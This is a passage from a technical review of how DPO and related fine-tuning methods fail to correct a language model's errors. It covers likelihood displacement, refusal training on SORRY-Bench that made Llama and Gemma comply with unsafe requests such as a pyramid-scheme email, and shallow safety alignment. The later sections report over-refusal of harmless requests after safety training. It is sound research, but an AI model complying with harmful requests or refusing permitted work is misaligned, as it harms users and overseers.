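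Kyunghyun Cho, one of Chen's co-authors, makes the point with a simplified loss in *Continued musing on DPO*. He replaces the logistic function with a hinge, which is zero once the model separates the pair at least as well as the reference model does. A model that starts as a copy of the reference model therefore has zero loss on every pair and learns nothing from those it misranks. The real DPO loss is less extreme because the weight on each pair's gradient starts at half its maximum and never quite reaches zero.

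A large lead can build up from small errors in individual tokens. If both responses are 200 tokens long, a lead of 20 nats amounts to 0.1 nats per token, so the wrong response's tokens are only about 10% more probable on average than the right response's.

### A perfectly trained model can keep the error

Training longer would eventually flip many of these pairs, but not necessarily all of them. Chen and colleagues also derive the ranking that a model would have if it optimised the DPO objective perfectly. If α is the true proportion of people who prefer the chosen response, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model (a standard model in which each response has a score and the difference between scores sets the odds of preferring one), then

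p*(chosen) / p*(rejected) = [ r(chosen) / r(rejected) ] × [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

where r is the reference model's probability and p* the perfectly trained model's. The same formula holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback when it maximises the correct reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the right answer, but the reference model gives the wrong one four times the probability. With β = 1, the raters' odds of 3 to 1 are multiplied by the reference model's odds of 1 to 4, giving 3 to 4. The wrong answer is still more probable, and further optimisation would not change that. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds are first raised to the tenth power, giving about 59,000 to 1, and the final odds favour the right answer by more than 14,000 to 1.

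A small β does not always correct the ranking. The factor of 59,000 equals about 11 nats, so if the reference model favours the wrong response by 20 nats, the perfectly trained model still favours it by about 9. Rearranging the formula shows that the trained model favours the right response only if α exceeds σ(βc), where c is the wrong response's lead in the reference model, in nats. At β = 0.1, more than 55% of raters must prefer the right response to overcome a lead of 2 nats, more than 88% for 20 nats and more than 99.3% for 50 nats.

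IPO, the variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap, has a stricter limit. Its loss reaches zero when the log-ratio has improved on the reference model's by exactly 1/(2τ), where τ is a hyperparameter. Chen and colleagues point out that if the wrong response's lead in the reference model is larger than this, zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking. With τ = 0.1, the model still ranks the pair wrongly at zero loss if that lead was more than 5 nats.

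This built-in pull explains only part of the observed ranking errors. "Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" uses individual raters' votes in AlpacaFarm to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would give. For Zephyr 7B it was between 86% and 100%, depending on β, while the actual accuracy was 54%. (These figures use the average log-probability per token, so the actual accuracy is higher than the 42% above.) Much of the shortfall must therefore come from training that ends far from the optimum. Most preference datasets record only one label per pair, and the loss treats that label as certain. The loss then keeps falling as the gap in favour of the preferred response widens, so in practice a wrong ranking survives because training stops before correcting it.

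### Long responses and the model's top answer

Because token probabilities multiply, longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality. People often prefer the longer response, which puts many chosen responses at a disadvantage. On the training split of Anthropic's data, using the average per token instead raises Pythia 2.8B's ranking accuracy from 46.6% to 53.5%, so some of the apparent errors are effects of length. However, Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, and the model generates text from the ordinary ones. They also found that the pairs hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones.

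Pairs of short factual answers should be easier to flip. In the Australian example, the reference model favours Sydney over Canberra by only 0.88 nats, so with β = 0.1 the pair flips once its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65. Even if the model had started with 98% for Sydney and 1% for Canberra, a lead of 4.6 nats, the loss would only have to fall to 0.49. The low flip rate in long conversational responses is therefore weak evidence that DPO would fail to correct a one-word error when the training pair contains it.

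Correcting the ranking of a pair may also leave the model's greedy answer unchanged, because that answer may be neither of the two responses. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, gave a small example using the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and made preference pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most probable response, which was not a preferred one. DPO made the correct responses more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but it also raised the probability of the omitted response. The experiment covers only one question and one small model.

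DPO can improve a model's win rate without correcting the pairs it ranks wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B at intervals during DPO, with GPT-4 judging its responses to 500 prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. They also varied the weight of the reference term in the loss from zero to twice its normal size. The two measures moved together only when this weight was high, which kept the model close to the reference model. Removing the reference term can therefore make rankings easier to correct but worsen the text the model generates.

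Two of Chen's co-authors, Zhang and Ranganath, later argued in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) that win rate is a better measure of a model than ranking accuracy. They set two conditions for evaluating a model from preference data: a response should score higher when people are more likely to prefer it, and each response should count in proportion to how often the model produces it. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second condition because it gives full weight to responses the model may almost never produce. For the same reason, DPO's loss can improve while the win rate falls, if probability moves to bad responses that are not in the data. This objection matters less for the work of Chen and colleagues, who used ranking accuracy to examine what training does and had declined to recommend it as a measure of quality.

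### Giving misranked pairs more weight

In the closest later measurement to the 2024 study's, Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly after DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset. A better reference model would not remove the problem, because even a Llama-3-8B model already trained on preferences misranked about 45% of the training pairs.

HyPO sets the reference model's margin to zero whenever that margin favours the rejected response. If the rejected response leads by 20 nats and β = 0.1, the push to correct the ranking starts at 88% of its maximum, compared with 50% under DPO. When the two responses draw level, the push is still 50%, compared with 12% under DPO. Where the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO. Under otherwise equal training conditions, a judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time,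 and HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, which still left about 40% of pairs in the wrong order.

Some of those pairs may be mislabelled, so a ranking that resists training is not always an error. When the reference model favours the better response and the annotator has chosen the worse one, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the annotator's mistake, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

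Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) also strengthen the correction on misranked pairs in *AMaPO*, but they set its size by comparing each pair with the others in the same training batch. They tested ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better response in each hard case has the worse style. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B. SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) uses no reference model and compares responses by their average log-probability per token.

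| Method | Easy cases | Equal style | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% |
| SimPO | 86.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% |
| AMaPO | 86.4% | 62.5% | 25.4% |

On hard cases, all three models score below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually favour the worse response because of its style. AMaPO corrects only a small part of this, and its benefits for generated text are uneven. One of its components removes the extra margin from pairs the model already ranks well. Leaving this component out raised the length-adjusted win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but lowered it from 26.3% to 22.3% on the base model.

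Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *FocalPO* that training should put less emphasis on misranked pairs, given the 2024 finding that DPO rarely corrects them. Compared with DPO, their method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% on Mistral-7B. A version that emphasised incorrect pairs did worse than DPO.

FocalPO's results conflict with those of HyPO and AMaPO less than they appear to. FocalPO classifies a pair by the model's improvement on the reference model, so a pair can count as correct while the rejected response is still more probable. The comparison between emphasising correct and incorrect pairs was also uneven, because the exponent that sets the strength of the emphasis was 0.05 for correct pairs and 1 for incorrect ones. The result shows that gently reducing the weight of difficult pairs can help, but it is poor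 evidence against gently increasing it.

Other researchers remove difficult pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identifies them by their high validation loss and reports better results without the hardest ones. In experiments with models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, larger models benefited from a higher proportion of difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) defines difficulty by how close the two responses' quality scores are. Ordinary DPO worked less well on 5,000 pairs with close scores than on 5,000 easy ones, but the paper cites evidence that discarding the difficult pairs can reduce truthfulness. Filtering may improve the average answer but exclude the model's most persistent errors from corrective training.

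### New samples and a newer reference model

Better weighting cannot help with a response that is missing from the data, because DPO does not directly change that response's probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) recommend reaching such responses by adding high-quality responses to the data and running DPO in rounds, with new samples and an updated reference model each time.

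Updating the reference model between rounds of training also makes a large lead easier to overcome. Suppose each round lowers the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.50. With β = 0.1, this moves the log-ratio by about 4.3 nats. The next round uses the improved model as its reference, so the gradient weight returns to its initial value, and a lead of 20 nats disappears in the fifth round. Without an update, the loss would have to fall to 0.13 in a single run. The drawback is that updating weakens the tie to the original model, which was meant to protect the model's existing abilities.

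Generating new samples throughout training takes a lot of compute. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch from the current model before training and mix it with existing off-policy data.

Deng and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on self-generated pairs. They sampled five responses per prompt from each model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. After DPO on these pairs, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B ranked 82.2% and 79.2% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly. The base versions, trained on other models' responses, scored 69.7% and 64.7%. The starting models differed as well as the data, so the self-generated pairs may not explain the higher scores. On the hard cases in RM-Bench, the instruction-tuned models scored only 12.9% and 15.1%, no better than the base versions, so training on self-generated pairs did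 not remove the preference for style over substance.

Adding the dominant error to each existing pair brings it into training with less compute. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) generates the reference model's greedy response to every prompt in advance. While the model still ranks a pair wrongly, the method also penalises that response, in proportion to how wrong the ranking is. Compared with DPO, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 41.8% to 46.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 78.2% on Gemma-2-9B. Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

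Whether the model misranks a pair is an imperfect signal for when to penalise the greedy response. If Canberra is preferred to Perth in the pair, the model in the Australian example already ranks the two correctly, so its greedy response, Sydney, is not penalised. Conversely, a misranked pair triggers the penalty even when the greedy response is good. Sun leaves open how to tell harmful greedy responses from acceptable ones, and does not report how often the penalty changed the model's top answer.

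## Refusal training that made models comply more often

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In its main experiment, training meant only to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests made both comply more often.

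### One prompt and two one-word answers

The researchers first looked for displacement in the simplest case they could build. Each prompt quoted a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing, and the answer was a single word. One epoch of SFT on 1,000 prompts taught the model to answer with words such as "No", "Never" or "Maybe" if the statement expressed the view that the ends justify the means, and with words such as "Yes" or "Sure" if it didn't. The researchers then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one preferred word and one rejected word. They did this ten times for each pair of words, using a different prompt each time, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

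| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
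| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants are the same word with different capitalization or a space in front, which a language model treats as separate tokens. When the two words in the pair were opposites, only variants of the preferred word gained probability, which is harmless. When the two words had similar meanings, words with a different or opposite meaning gained probability too.

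The rise of "Yes" was brief. The table shows the largest falls between any two points in training, rather than the change from start to finish. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never". By step 25 it was no longer among the words that had gained most, and "no" with a space in front had gained 0.90, so the finished model gave the intended answer in a different spelling. In Gemma-2B the effect was weaker from the start. "Yeah" was among the words that gained most in one run out of ten, and "yes" in two, where it gained less than 0.01.

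"Yes" lasted longer with IPO. In OLMo-1B, its probability had risen by an average of 0.50 at step 25, before "no" replaced it. Stopping there would have left "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer, with an average probability of at least one half. Developers seldom train on a prompt 100 times, so the early steps may matter more in practice than the end of this experiment.

### A safety dataset made mostly of refusals

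Razin and colleagues ran the safety experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many unsafe requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. The researchers removed 15 of its 450 basic prompts, used 85% of the rest (about 370) for training, and kept the others for testing.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, so the data were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and in those pairs DPO penalised one refusal in favour of the other.

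After one epoch, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. For example, before training, Llama gave two almost identical refusals to a request for an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the result.

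Two further checks suggest that the similarity of the responses caused the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset, and so did training only on pairs of compliant responses. Choosing the preferred response at random when both were of the same type also gave similar results, so the reward model's preference for some refusals over others did not cause the drop.

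How much the refusal rate drops probably depends heavily on the training settings. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss over the first epoch. In a later test by Luo and colleagues, ordinary DPO also lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate, but the drop was only about a seventh as large. Razin's group does not claim the effect is universal, since many developers have used DPO successfully.

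### How a preference for "No" can raise "Yes"

When the logits can move freely, the chosen answer in a single-token pair cannot lose probability. But a real network calculates each logit from two lists of numbers, and Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the way training changes both. The *hidden embedding*, h, represents the prompt and any response so far. The *unembedding*, W, represents a token, and each token has its own. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

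One step of DPO on a pair of single tokens makes three changes. It adds a small multiple of h to the preferred token's unembedding, subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's, and moves h itself in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected). This last change affects every logit, because all tokens share the same h. For a token z outside the pair, to a first approximation,

change in logit of z ∝ W(z) · [ W(preferred) − W(rejected) ]

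So the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point in the direction from the rejected word's unembedding to the preferred word's, and these tokens don't have to resemble the preferred word.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can favour "Yes". Negative values of the first coordinate represent denial and positive values represent affirmation, and "Never" is a stronger denial than "No". The hidden embedding starts at (0.5, 0.8), and the step size is 0.1.

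| Word | Unembedding | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−3, 3) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | (−6, 3) | −0.60 | 0.16 | −2.50 | 0.04 |
| Yes | (3, −3) | −0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (3, 0), which points towards affirmation. The step therefore moves the hidden embedding to (0.8, 0.8), which raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.9 and lowers that of "No" by the same amount. The direct change to the unembedding of "No" recovers only 0.1 of that drop. The loss has still fallen, because "No" has moved further ahead of "Never", but a second step makes "Yes" the most probable answer, with a probability of about 0.8.

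The example also suggests why the effect can be temporary. If every step had the same size, the changes to the unembedding of "No" would build up until "No" overtook "Yes" again on the thirteenth step. DPO's updates shrink as the pair separates, so with β = 0.1 the recovery would take far longer.

In the real models, the difference between the two unembeddings was mostly at right angles to the preferred word's own unembedding. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part at right angles had a length of 3.14, and the part along the preferred word's unembedding had a length of 0.16. The part at right angles was longer for all six combinations in the first table. Directions in this space often correspond to meanings, which is how a word with the opposite meaning can gain probability.

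### A similarity score for whole responses

In a longer response, the model computes a new hidden embedding at every position, and the similarity of these embeddings between the two responses also affects displacement. Razin and colleagues summarise this in the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, score:

CHES = H(preferred) · H(rejected) − ‖H(preferred)‖²

H is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in a response, and ‖H‖² is the squared length of H. The higher the score, the more the preferred response's probability should fall.

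The formula relies on two simplifications. The derivation treats each hidden embedding as a separate trainable quantity, although a real network computes them all from shared parameters. The derivation also includes a coefficient for every pair of positions, but the score sets every coefficient to one. In the models and datasets tested, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so the score gives many terms the wrong sign.

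The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. The researchers sorted the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a separate model on each group. In all three models they tested, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict this.

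CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so each extra token in the rejected response usually adds to the score. The researchers therefore used a length-adjusted version for the safety data. This version tended to give higher scores to pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses than to pairs with one of each.

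Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar condition without referring to embeddings. Let g be the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. For one small step of DPO,

change in log p(chosen) ≈ C × ( ‖g(chosen)‖² − g(chosen) · g(rejected) )

change in log p(rejected) ≈ C × ( g(chosen) · g(rejected) − ‖g(rejected)‖² )

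where C is a positive number. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, which they call *gradient entanglement*. The first line gives the condition for displacement that Mouiche and Bahi also use. It has the same form as CHES, with gradients in place of summed embeddings.

The second line shows that the rejected response can become more probable, which is another danger for safety training. Suppose the squared lengths are 9 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. With C = 1, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 4 and the rejected one's by 1. If the squared lengths are swapped, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's by 4. The gap widens by 3 in both cases, so the loss changes by the same amount. On a dataset of summaries, both responses tended to become more probable in Mistral 7B and less probable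 in Llama-3 8B. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the model has become less likely to produce an unsafe rejected response.

### What stopped the fall in refusals

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies in the safety experiment. They added an SFT term to the loss, replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones, and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The middle columns show the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability.

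| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. Displacement alone is therefore a poor indicator of harm. After filtering, much of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals, since the models refused more often but were less likely to use the preferred wording.

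The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. If the researchers kept to one epoch and their usual batch size of 32, the model received a single update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly well, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares.

The human-labelled data always paired a refusal with a compliant response, which avoided the problem of two similar responses. The responses also came from other models. Such off-policy data should make squeezing worse, yet here it did better than on-policy data. The comparison is not exact, because the run on human-labelled data used a learning rate five times lower.

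An SFT term adds a quantity proportional to ‖g(chosen)‖² to the chosen response's rate of change. This quantity is never negative, so with enough weight it overcomes the entanglement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline of chosen responses, though it did not test the same loss without the term.

Training that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling can still shift probability from the rejected response to responses outside the training pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows this in a small simulation of four prompts, each with four possible responses, two of which formed the training pair. DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, prevented the fall. On one prompt, however, the chosen response gained almost nothing, and responses outside the pair gained instead. DPO with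 an SFT term avoided this, but a real language model trained that way drifted away from the reference model.

Filtering also discards whatever the model could have learned from the similar pairs. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep pairs whose two responses are about equally probable, but don't apply DPO's loss to them. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each one makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combines the results into a single update. This improved length-adjusted win rates, which don't measure whether a model still refuses the requests it refused before.

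### Did an old error survive, or did a suppressed one return?

Squeezing moves probability to the answer that was already most likely. In Razin and colleagues' account, probability moves instead to answers that lie in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one, regardless of how likely those answers already were.

The single-prompt experiment fits the geometric account better. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "no" with a leading space rose by 0.90, so it started at 0.10 or less. It also overtook "Yes", which had a probability of at least 0.40 after 5 steps. If probability had moved to the leading answer, "Yes" would have gained instead. Both effects could still operate in longer responses, where the chosen and rejected texts soon have different contexts.

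In the safety experiment, compliance was probably not the dominant error on most of the prompts where behaviour changed, because refusal is probably the most likely response of a model that refuses in both of two random samples. On these prompts, an unsafe answer that earlier safety training had suppressed seems to have become likely again. On the minority of prompts where the models complied from the start, the old error may well have survived, but the published refusal rates do not separate the two groups.

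A small Brazilian model gives a clearer example of an error surviving training. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach refusals with DPO. In one of them, each pair set a good refusal against the harmful answer the model had actually given. Training separated the two responses almost perfectly, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out requests, and its answers to prompts from the training set did not change either.

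Displacement cannot explain this failure, because the preferred refusals became more probable. Their reward in the training log was +0.85, where the reward is β times the change in log-probability from the reference model. With β = 0.1, that is a gain of 8.5 nats, which made the refusals about 5,000 times more probable. A refusal that starts out improbable enough remains less probable than the harmful answer even after such a gain. The near-perfect training accuracy measured only improvement over the reference model, which can happen without the refusal overtaking the harmful answer.

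SFT on refusals succeeded where DPO had failed. The second generation of the model refused about 1 to 3% of 218 held-out unsafe requests before this training and 97.2% afterwards. The training also made the model refuse requests that it should have answered. An early version, with little general-purpose text in the training mix, refused half of a small set of such requests, and the final version refused 9.2% of a larger set. The SFT and DPO results don't form a controlled comparison, because the DPO attempt described above used the first generation of the model. However, a later DPO attempt on the second generation also failed. Menezes and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that DPO compares two complete texts, while the model's first token largely decides whether it refuses.

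### How far into a response refusal training reaches

The importance of a response's first few words could also explain why a suppressed answer returns so easily. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models. At each position in a harmful response, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They also found that base models produced harmful text far less often when a response began with a standard refusal phrase. Much of the effect of safety training may therefore come from making the model likely to begin with such a phrase.

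*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this pattern from the gradients. Once a response has begun as a refusal or as an answer, a base model usually continues in the same way with high confidence. If a later token already has probability 0.99, the SFT gradient on its logit is only −0.01, compared with −0.90 for an opening token with probability 0.10. A DPO penalty on such a likely token is also weak. Training therefore changes the opening much more than what follows. The derivation assumes this consistency in the base model and applies to updates that start from that model.

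If safety training left the later parts of a harmful answer largely intact, a method that makes the opening of a refusal less likely could bring back the old behaviour without the model relearning it. This explanation fits the drop in refusals after DPO, but it is an inference, because Razin and colleagues did not compare their models with the original base models.

Later measurements partly support this account. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that are more probable under a base model than under a safety-trained one. The count was higher in harmful contexts than in ordinary ones at every position, which the paper interprets as a sign of incomplete training. But any token that safety training has made less likely adds to the count, so a high count could equally reflect successful suppression. The comparison also paired Llama-3.1-8B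 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, so some of the differences may come from the change of base model.

A model can continue a harmful answer while its internal state still distinguishes that answer from a harmless one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines the hidden states at the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply. These states separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further a response had progressed. States at the response's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

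Newer training methods have a stronger effect on later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training suppresses each token in 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. In each of three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the paper's staged method as with standard DPO. Standard DPO still had some effect beyond the opening, with an average suppression of 3.3 between positions 20 and 100, compared with 9.0 for the staged method.

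*SAVeR²* (2026), a method for models that reason before answering, also made the model differ greatly from the base model throughout its responses to unsafe prompts, with little change on general ones. Both results describe how far training moved the probabilities. Training can make one unsafe response much less likely while making another more likely, so researchers who measure depth also need to count how often the model generates unsafe responses.

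### When the lost probability makes a model too cautious

Displacement during safety training can also occur alongside more refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a preference dataset with safety labels. They compared DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a DPO variant that uses the labels to reverse the preference when only the preferred response is unsafe and to drop the pair when both responses are.

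In Gemma-2, both DPO and SafeDPO considerably lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Yet across the model families, these two methods were among the best at preventing harmful answers. They also reduced text quality and made models refuse more harmless requests. IPO caused less over-refusal but improved safety only slightly.

The starting models and the data may explain why Cherednichenko and Klypa's results differed so much from those in SORRY-Bench. They began with base models that had received only general instruction training, so many of the rejected responses they penalised were probably harmful answers rather than refusals. They did not test this explanation. SafeDPO's filter would not remove the main problem in the SORRY-Bench data, because it keeps pairs in which both responses are safe.

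Their own method, Suan, weights each pair by how the current model ranks the two responses, without reference to the starting model. A pair that the model ranks badly wrong gets almost the full weight, and the weight shrinks once the model ranks the preferred response clearly higher. A separate term pulls the probabilities of both responses back towards their original values. Suan came close to DPO's level of safety with fewer unnecessary refusals, and the preferred responses did not show the same decline.

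In one of the tests, setting β to 0.01 for Llama-3.1 made DPO's output deteriorate so badly that the rate of harmful answers was no longer a useful measure of safety. A model that produces incoherent text gives little harmful help, whether or not it has learned to refuse.

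## Confident factual errors before and after fine-tuning

In real training runs, supervised fine-tuning leaves many factual errors in place, even though every update raises the probability of the right answer and, in the Australian example, enough updates always put Canberra first. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models until the training loss had levelled off, then tested them on the training examples. Across ten datasets, the models had failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

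### Testing a model on its own training data

Free-text answers are hard to mark automatically, so Xue and colleagues turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, which they used only for testing. They kept the original response as the correct option and added several plausible but wrong ones. For the prompt "Explain what deep learning is", the correct option is "a machine learning method based on neural networks" and one wrong option is "a rule-based system".

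Each model answered every question five times. An example counted as unlearned if the share of correct answers was below 0.2. One correct answer out of five is exactly 0.2, so the model had to be wrong all five times.

This threshold is an unreliable test for dominant errors. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 24% chance of being wrong five times in a row, even though it favours no wrong answer. The model in the Australian example does favour one, but it still answers correctly a quarter of the time, so the test would miss its dominant error about three times in four. The same examples remained unlearned across random seeds, so pure guessing is unlikely to explain most of them. Even so, the share of examples with a dominant error could be higher or lower than 15.3%.

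### Five reasons an example stays unlearned

Xue and colleagues looked for causes in the 1,000 most consistent failures and tried a separate remedy for each cause.

| Cause | Share | Remedy | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the background knowledge | 18.7% | Further pretraining on related documents | About 8 to 14 |
| The label conflicts with what the base model learned in pretraining | 13.2% | Further pretraining on related documents | 1.6 to 2.8 |
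| Training examples contradict each other | 14.1% | Removing wrong examples and keeping conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later training data overwrite earlier data | 17.4% | Shuffling the data and repeating forgotten parts | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Rare or complex patterns get too little training | 14.6% | More epochs, for as long as validation results improve | 1.8 to 1.9 |

The shares add up to 78%, so more than a fifth of the failures are unexplained. Only the conflict with pretraining directly describes a wrong answer the model already favoured. When later data overwrite earlier data, the model may have learned the right answer and then lost it. When two labels contradict each other, the model can't match both.

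The 13.2% is also a doubtful measure of surviving errors. Xue and colleagues attributed a failure to this cause only if the model's answer probabilities differed greatly before and after fine-tuning (a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.3). A wrong answer that remained the most probable because training had barely changed the probabilities would not be counted.

Longer training helped little with examples where the base model lacked the background knowledge. On medical questions, the model learned 65.3% of this material after 2 epochs and 66.8% after 10, while further pretraining raised the share to 82.1%. One possible reason is that SFT can make a particular response more probable without enabling the model to select the same fact in a multiple-choice question.

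### Confident answers that contradict the label

Xue and colleagues also have a test that comes closer to identifying dominant errors. The base model answers each multiple-choice question before fine-tuning. If its answer is wrong and has a probability above a threshold, which they don't specify, they record a confident conflict. Some conflicts arise because the world has changed since pretraining. In one of their examples, OLMo2 tends to name Donald Trump as the current US president, while the fine-tuning data, written for 2023, name Joe Biden.

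In four datasets covering science, medicine, common sense and social situations, between 9.3% and 15.2% of the examples produced a confident conflict. Each of these is a dominant error of the base model, at least among the available options. Xue and colleagues don't report how many of these examples were still wrong after SFT, which would measure survival directly.

The attempted remedy was to collect documents about the disputed facts, mix them with general text, continue pretraining the base model on the mixture, and then repeat supervised fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of confident conflicts by only about a quarter, from 14.5% to 10.7% for Qwen 7B on medical questions.

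Accuracy after the repeated SFT was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher with the further pretraining than without it. The gain may be small because the confident errors that further pretraining failed to remove also survived SFT, or because SFT alone had already corrected most of the conflicts. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show how much of the 15.3% comes from dominant errors. In OLMo2-7B, further pretraining aimed at both missing and conflicting knowledge also lowered scores on six broad benchmarks by between 1.2% and 8.1%.

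### Instruction tuning and near-certain mistakes

A wrong answer can also gain probability during fine-tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow requests through SFT and usually preference training. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions with greedy decoding. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and places, and the rest came from TriviaQA.

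Huang and colleagues define a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and call an error confident if that mean is at least 0.95. A three-token name that meets this threshold has a probability of at least 0.86 as a whole. A confident error of up to 13 tokens has a probability above one half, so no other wording can be more probable, and the error is a dominant error of the model that produces it.

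The last two columns of the table give the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
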